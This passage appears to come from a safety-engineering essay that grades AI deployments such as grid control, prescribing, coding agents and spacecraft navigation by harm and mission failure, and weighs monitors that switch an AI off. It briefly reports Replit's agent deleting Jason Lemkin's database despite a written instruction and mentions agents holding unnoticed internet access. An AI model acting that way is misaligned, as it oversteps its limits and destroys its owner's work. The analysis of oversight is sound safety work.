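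Asking for approval every time would cause the fatigue that Tencent is trying to avoid, so some growth in permissions is hard to prevent. Companies sometimes plan this growth. Stability Solutions, which makes a public-facing agent, has employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent sees them, and expects to drop this check as the agent improves. MIL-STD-882E recommends reassessing control categories when engineers put old software functions into a larger combined system, and the same rule would suit an agent that gets a new tool.

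An agent may also have more access than its owner thinks. In Anthropic's misconfigured hacking exercises, anyone who graded the agents by their instructions would have missed their internet access. IMDA prefers technical limits to written ones because a prompt that forbids a tool is weaker than an access control that stops the agent from using it. For example, a written instruction did not protect Jason Lemkin's database from Replit's agent.

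### Advice without authority

An agent with read-only access can still cause harm, because people act on what it tells them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, warns of over-reliance even at level 1 of an autonomy scale by Morris and colleagues. In the FDA's more serious trial example, a model that can't discharge anyone could still lead staff to send a vulnerable participant home, because they have agreed to follow its answer.

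Influence is a better measure than authority for such systems, but it is harder to check. An administrator can look up whether a dispatch agent has permission to send crews. Someone has to watch dispatchers work, or show some of them deliberately bad suggestions, to find out how much the agent influences them. If dispatchers began following half of the wrong suggestions instead of one in 50, the read-only agent in the table would cause 25 times as many wrong dispatches with no change in its permissions.

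### Combining authority with consequences

Grading authority can't replace grading physical harm and mission failure. The consequences of a failure determine T, how rare the failure has to be. Authority and influence help determine m, how many of the agent's mistakes turn into failures. An organisation needs both T and m to work out how much assurance to require. If it graded only authority, it would give the same grade to an agent that permanently deletes old lunch menus and one that sends ambulances, as long as both acted on their own.

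A single authority grade for the whole agent may not be enough either. Replit's agent could destroy Lemkin's project without asking him, but the project's database gave it no obvious way to injure anyone. Another agent might be free to rewrite its owner's files but need approval before changing the settings on a patient's infusion pump. That agent has more authority over the mission than over anyone's safety, so the two should be graded separately. An organisation that used one grade for both would have to choose the higher one, and would end up testing the agent's changes to the pump settings as if nobody checked them.

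## Does separate grading change which deployments come out on top?

Separate grading changes the ranking slightly, and even that change depends on how graders weigh losing a spacecraft against losing lives. In an illustrative trial with eight uses of AI, adding a mission grade moves uncrewed spacecraft navigation from joint last to second and pushes a consumer chatbot out of the top three. A single scale that takes the higher of the two grades has nearly the same effect. Keeping both grades is more useful for deciding what evidence to collect than for ranking, because a system that people can safely switch off needs a different argument from one that has to keep running.

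### Two scales from 0 to 4

The scales in this trial are an illustration and don't come from any published standard:

| Grade | Physical harm | Mission failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injury | Someone has to repeat a task |
| 1 | Injuries that heal | Delay or extra work, but the activity still reaches its goal |
| 2 | Permanent injury | The activity misses part of its goal |
| 3 | One to nine deaths | The activity misses most of its goal, but the organisation can recover |
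| 4 | Ten or more deaths | The activity loses its goal for good |

Each grade reflects the worst credible consequence of one mistake. A consequence is credible if a comparable failure has already caused it, or if the mistake could lead to it without anything unusual happening in between. Neither likelihood nor a person's approval affects the grade. The scales cover accidents, not deliberate misuse. Financial costs have their own column, so they can't raise either grade.

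| Deployment | Harm | Mission | Worst credible consequence | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | 3 | 1 | A user follows dangerous medical advice and dies; a bad update delays other users' answers by a few hours | Little |
| Medical prescribing | 3 | 2 | A patient dies of bleeding after the AI wrongly renews a drug; other patients go without medicine | Damages to patients |
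| Grid control | 4 | 3 | A wrong voltage setting starts a national blackout | Very large losses across the economy |
| Grid demand forecasting | 0 | 1 | Operators have to bring in reserve power stations at short notice | Higher costs for some hours |
| Coding agent with production access | 0 | 3 | The agent deletes a company's live database, and staff restore it from a copy the agent can't reach | Lost sales |
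| Bank's payment agent | 1 | 3 | The agent holds up a day's payments, and a few customers fall ill because they can't buy medicine | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars |
| AI research inside a laboratory | 0 | 2 | A safety monitor doesn't work, and the laboratory has to build it again | Computing time and salaries |
| Uncrewed spacecraft navigation | 0 | 4 | The probe misses its planet | $125 million for a probe like the Mars Climate Orbiter |

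Two rows are based on failures of ordinary software, because the losses would be similar if AI did the same job. The payment agent's row uses Knight Capital's runaway trades, and the other uses the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The coding agent's row is based on the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. He recovered it, so the mission grade is 3. An agent that could also delete the backups would get a 4.

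### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs in a state-supervised pilot. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but some of the remaining drugs can kill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal and refer them to a physician if they report any. The harm grade is 3 because a missed warning sign could lead to a death.

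The mission grade is lower because patients have other ways to get their medicine. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without a prescriber's approval, either a 30-day supply or the amount last dispensed. Some patients will still miss doses, so the activity could fail at part of its goal.

The pilot's early record is reassuring but doesn't show how the AI performs without physician review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The reviewing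 clinicians sometimes disagreed with the AI, and Doctronic rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most.

"Medical prescribing" is also too broad for one pair of grades. Besides the acne pilot, Utah has since added pilots for refills and pelvic floor care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A wrong acne cream should probably get a 1 for harm.

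### Voltage control in Japan

Chubu Electric Power Grid has used AI to help control voltage in Japan's Nagano region since May 2023. The company previously set generator voltages in advance, at values calculated for the most severe conditions. Other equipment had to make most of the adjustments as solar power fluctuated, and the extra work threatened to raise maintenance costs. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes how engineers calculated the best settings for a year of past conditions and trained AI models on them. The models now suggest settings to operators based on live conditions.

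These are narrow models built for one task. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes another, which learned by trial and error and whose developers installed a prototype in the control centre of China's Jiangsu grid. Frontier models mostly work further from the equipment. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, place large language models mainly in utilities' business systems. The agencies warn that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. The grades in the table would apply to a frontier model if a utility gave it Chubu's task and let it act alone.

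ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, says gaps in voltage control were among the causes of the Iberian blackout. Eight reported deaths would give a blackout a 3 for harm. But *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares actual deaths with the number expected without the blackout, and estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain from the day of the blackout to two days later, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Even 28 extra deaths would justify a 4.

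The estimate has weaknesses. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. But the blackout happened in mild weather, and a similar one in a heatwave could be worse. A grade based on the worst credible consequence should therefore be 4, whatever the exact number of deaths in April 2025.

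### Demand forecasts

Demand forecasting is common, and its benefits are mostly financial. In *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, Larson (2026) reports that two American utilities saved $20 million by using AI to optimise which power stations run, and up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasts. If a forecast is wrong, operators can normally call on reserves. The electricity then costs more but keeps flowing, so the error scores 0 for harm and 1 for mission.

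The low grade assumes that the AI only forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, also describes software that recommends actions to operators in real time. A utility might start with forecasts, later add recommendations and keep the low grade.

### Four ways to rank the same grades

An organisation with few safety engineers has to decide which deployments they should examine first. The two grades can produce different lists, depending on how it combines them:

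| Ranking rule | Top of the list |
|---|---|
| Harm grade alone | Grid control (4), then prescribing and the chatbot (3 each) |
| Higher of the two grades | Grid control and spacecraft navigation (4 each), then a four-way tie (3 each) |
| Higher of the two grades, with the lower grade breaking ties | Grid control (4 and 3), spacecraft navigation (4 and 0), prescribing (3 and 2) |
| Harm grade first, with the mission grade breaking ties | Grid control, prescribing, the chatbot |

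Grid control ranks first under every rule. Spacecraft navigation changes rank the most, from a tie for last when only harm is graded to at or near the top under both rules that use the higher grade. The coding agent and the payment agent also rise, into a four-way tie with prescribing and the chatbot.

Most of that change in ranking comes from grading mission failure at all. An organisation that recorded only the higher grade for each deployment would also notice the probe. Recording the lower grade as well only separates deployments that would otherwise tie, such as prescribing and the coding agent.

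The last rule produces the same top three as harm alone. Under it, the mission grade never lifts a deployment above a more dangerous one, so it suits an organisation that ranks any death as worse than any lost mission, as the European space standards do. The middle two rules put the probe in the top three because they treat a 4 for mission as equal to a 4 for harm, which equates the permanent loss of one spacecraft with ten deaths. Few people would accept that as a moral judgement, though a space agency might accept it as a way to divide its engineers' time.

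Without a rule for comparing the two scales, the grades give only a partial ranking. Grid control ranks above prescribing because its grades are at least as high on both scales. Prescribing is higher than the payment agent on harm but lower on mission, so the grades alone don't determine which of those two ranks higher.

### Two disputed grades

The forecasting and AI research rows have a harm grade of 0 because any injury would be several steps removed from the mistake. A stricter analyst could reasonably count those indirect injuries.

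A wrong forecast could lead operators to run too few power stations, and equipment could then start disconnecting. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, includes a similar chain, from a sabotaged forecast to outages in several systems. The review has little evidence on such chains, classifying only 23 sources as relevant to failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 for new AI abilities. Its chain also starts with an attacker, though an accidental error of the same size would mislead operators just as much. If a wrong forecast could credibly cause a blackout, forecasting should have the same grades as grid control, 4 and 3.

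AI research could end in injuries if a faulty monitor let a later model take dangerous actions. An analyst who found this credible might raise the harm grade from 0 to 4. The results below use the higher grade first and the lower one to break ties:

| Grades changed | Top under harm alone | Top under the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grid control, then prescribing and the chatbot | Grid control, spacecraft navigation, prescribing |
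| Forecasting | Grid control and forecasting, then prescribing and the chatbot | Grid control and forecasting, then spacecraft navigation |
| AI research | Grid control and AI research, then prescribing and the chatbot | Grid control, AI research, spacecraft navigation |
| Both | Grid control, forecasting and AI research | Grid control and forecasting, then AI research |

The probe stays in the top three when one grade changes and drops to fourth when both do. Ranking by harm alone then gives the same top three deployments as ranking by harm and task failure together. The probe could also drop to fourth if analysts count a faulty update as one mistake. An update could repeat the same dangerous advice or renewal thousands of times, which could raise the harm grades for both the chatbot and prescribing to 4.

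The top three therefore depend at least as much on how far analysts trace indirect harm as on whether they use one scale or two. The number of places also matters, because the probe would qualify in all of these versions if an organisation gave its strictest assurance to every deployment with a 4 on either scale.

### Stopping safely and keeping going

Grid control and spacecraft navigation both have 4 as the higher of their two grades, but they need different evidence. For the spacecraft, engineers need to show that navigation will continue through a fault or recover before the spacecraft reaches its planet. Once they have established that it can't injure anyone, they don't need further evidence about injury. If a record contains only the higher grade, a reviewer has to go back to the hazard analysis to find out which evidence is needed.

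A high harm grade usually calls for proof of a safe stop, meaning that the system can reach a harmless state and will do so in time. A high mission grade calls for proof of continuity and recovery:

| Deployment | Evidence of a safe stop | Evidence of continuity and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prescribing | Doubtful renewals reach a physician before the patient gets the drug | Patients get their medicine before they run out, even if the AI is off |
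| Bank's payment agent | Held payments can't leave customers' accounts | Staff can restore payments within the bank's time limit |
| Coding agent | The agent can't change anything after someone revokes its access | Staff have restored the product from a backup in a recent test |
| Spacecraft navigation | Little, once the probe is far from people | The probe can finish an engine burn despite a fault |

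In their guidance on AI in industrial systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly list reduced availability and risks to physical safety as separate effects of AI failures. They want AI systems to fail "without disrupting critical operations" and operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

### Switching off the AI that controls a grid

Suppose a utility lets an AI system set grid voltages by itself and adds a monitor that switches the AI off if a command looks dangerous. Unlike a boiler, the grid still needs control after that, so something else has to take over at once.

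People may be too slow to respond. In the Iberian blackout, the cascade of disconnections took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication, so an operator who needed five minutes to understand an alarm would be too late. An automatic fallback could work faster, and Chubu's older method, a simple system that uses voltages calculated in advance, might be suitable. Engineers would have to recalculate those voltages as the grid changed, since values that were safe before a region built more solar farms may not be safe afterwards.

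The monitor can also cause blackouts, by switching off a healthy AI system when the fallback can't cope. In a simplified model, the expected number of blackouts a year is

B = dm + sq

Here d is the number of dangerous commands a year, m is the share that the monitor misses, s is the number of times a year that it switches the AI off, and q is the chance that the grid fails after a switch-off. The model assumes that every missed command causes a blackout. Suppose the AI issues one dangerous command a year, and engineers are choosing between two monitors:

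| Monitor | Share missed (m) | Switch-offs a year (s) | Blackouts if q is 1 in 1,000 | Blackouts if q is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 in 100 | 12 | One in 45 years | One in 99 years |
| Strict | 1 in 1,000 | 120 | One in 8 years | One in 455 years |

The strict monitor misses fewer dangerous commands than the lenient one, so it looks safer if you count only the AI's mistakes. But it leads to more than five times as many blackouts with the weaker fallback, and fewer than a quarter as many with the better one. Engineers need to know q to tell which monitor is safer, and finding q requires evidence about continuity.

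They can't get all of that evidence from ordinary use. To support a q of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 switch-offs without a failure, which would take 25 years at 120 a year. Most tests would have to be simulations, with some run on real equipment away from the live grid. The hardest cases, such as a switch-off on a sunny afternoon just after a large power station has failed, deserve extra attention.

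Recovery needs separate evidence, because a good fallback will still fail occasionally. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so a utility could have the staff who normally work with the AI rehearse restarting the grid without it. Engineers would also need to find out what went wrong before turning the AI back on. That may be difficult, because an expert told Utility Dive that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*).

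A blackout can kill people, so a thorough safety team would ask for all of this evidence even without a mission grade. For grid control, the mission grade is mainly a reminder. It matters more for the probe and the payment agent, where a safety team could find little risk of injury and stop work before anyone asked for proof of recovery.

Even two separate grades can understate the danger of stopping a system. Prescribing has a mission grade of only 2, but some patients who relied on the service could be in danger if it stopped. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking medicine as prescribed, although most of those deaths have nothing to do with late renewals. Analysts should therefore record the effect of switching a system off beside the two grades. This would identify both prescribing and grid control as systems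 that need to keep running to keep people safe.

### Who chooses the grade?

A provider could avoid safety checks by calling its product mission-critical and giving it a 0 for harm. A company's description of its product can be far from what the product does. Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its service created no doctor–patient relationship, while its AI was helping to issue prescriptions. Utah's AI office considered what the service did and proposed deleting both statements for prescription renewals.

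Regulators can treat a harm grade the same way. They can require the provider to derive it from a hazard analysis, as NASA does when it decides whether software is safety-critical, and have someone else check the result. A separate harm grade makes that check easier, because a reviewer can disprove a grade of 0 by finding one credible route to an injury. But if nobody reviews the harm grade, two grades are as easy to manipulate as one.

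### Could a mission grade distract people from injuries?

This is a serious worry, because missions usually have budgets, deadlines and managers who want them to succeed. In a small example from the agencies' guidance, a utility uses AI to predict generator breakdowns, with three targets: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. None concerns injuries. The only risk the example gives for a wrong prediction is that staff might replace equipment too early. It doesn't mention a missed breakdown, which could be more dangerous.

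An organisation can reduce the problem by making the harm grade a condition that no mission benefit can offset. It can also fix the order in which it collects evidence, as Utah did when it asked Doctronic for safety measurements first and left most measurements of benefit for later phases. That protects safety work at the start of a project, when people are paying attention. But engineers' time is still limited, and if a second scale adds work that the organisation doesn't hire anyone to do, some of the time for it will come from safety work.

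### The cost of two scales

Assigning a second grade takes little work compared with collecting the evidence for it. In the trial, six of the eight deployments have at least one grade of 3 or more. If the organisation kept only the higher grade and asked for both kinds of evidence for each of the six, it would need 12 sets. With both grades, it could ask for evidence of a safe stop only where the harm grade was 3 or more, and evidence of continuity only where the mission grade was 3 or more, for a total of seven sets.

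The saving is smaller than it appears. This rule would drop five sets of evidence, including continuity evidence for prescribing, which patients may need. An organisation with a single grade could also identify and drop unnecessary evidence by reading its own hazard analysis. The cost argument for using two grades is therefore strongest in organisations with hundreds of deployments, where managers see the grades but rarely read the analyses behind them.

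### Models without a fixed mission

Grading the deployment instead of the model solves most of this problem. A consumer chatbot is harder to grade because the provider doesn't know its users' missions. One user wants a recipe, and another wants help with a business that will close if the advice is wrong. The chatbot's mission grade of 1 covers only the provider's activity, not what either user could lose.

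An organisation can grade its reliance on a chatbot only if it knows its employees are using one. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without their organisation's approval, for example to diagnose faults in critical infrastructure. Suppose an engineer at a utility asks a public chatbot how to reconnect a substation. The provider has graded the chatbot only for general use, and the utility hasn't graded it at all. Using two scales instead of one wouldn't help until the utility found out what the engineer was doing.

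### Misuse and violations of rights

The objection that misuse and violations of rights fit neither scale has no good answer. A mission grade can't cover an attack that succeeds. If the harm scale included injuries from misuse, a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon would get a 4. So would most other products that gave the public open access to the same model, and the grade would no longer distinguish between them. Frontier developers' capability thresholds handle that danger better, because they apply to the model.

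Unfair treatment needs a separate check too. Like the hiring agent that rejects everyone over 50, a prescribing system could get low grades on both scales while turning away patients who speak little English.
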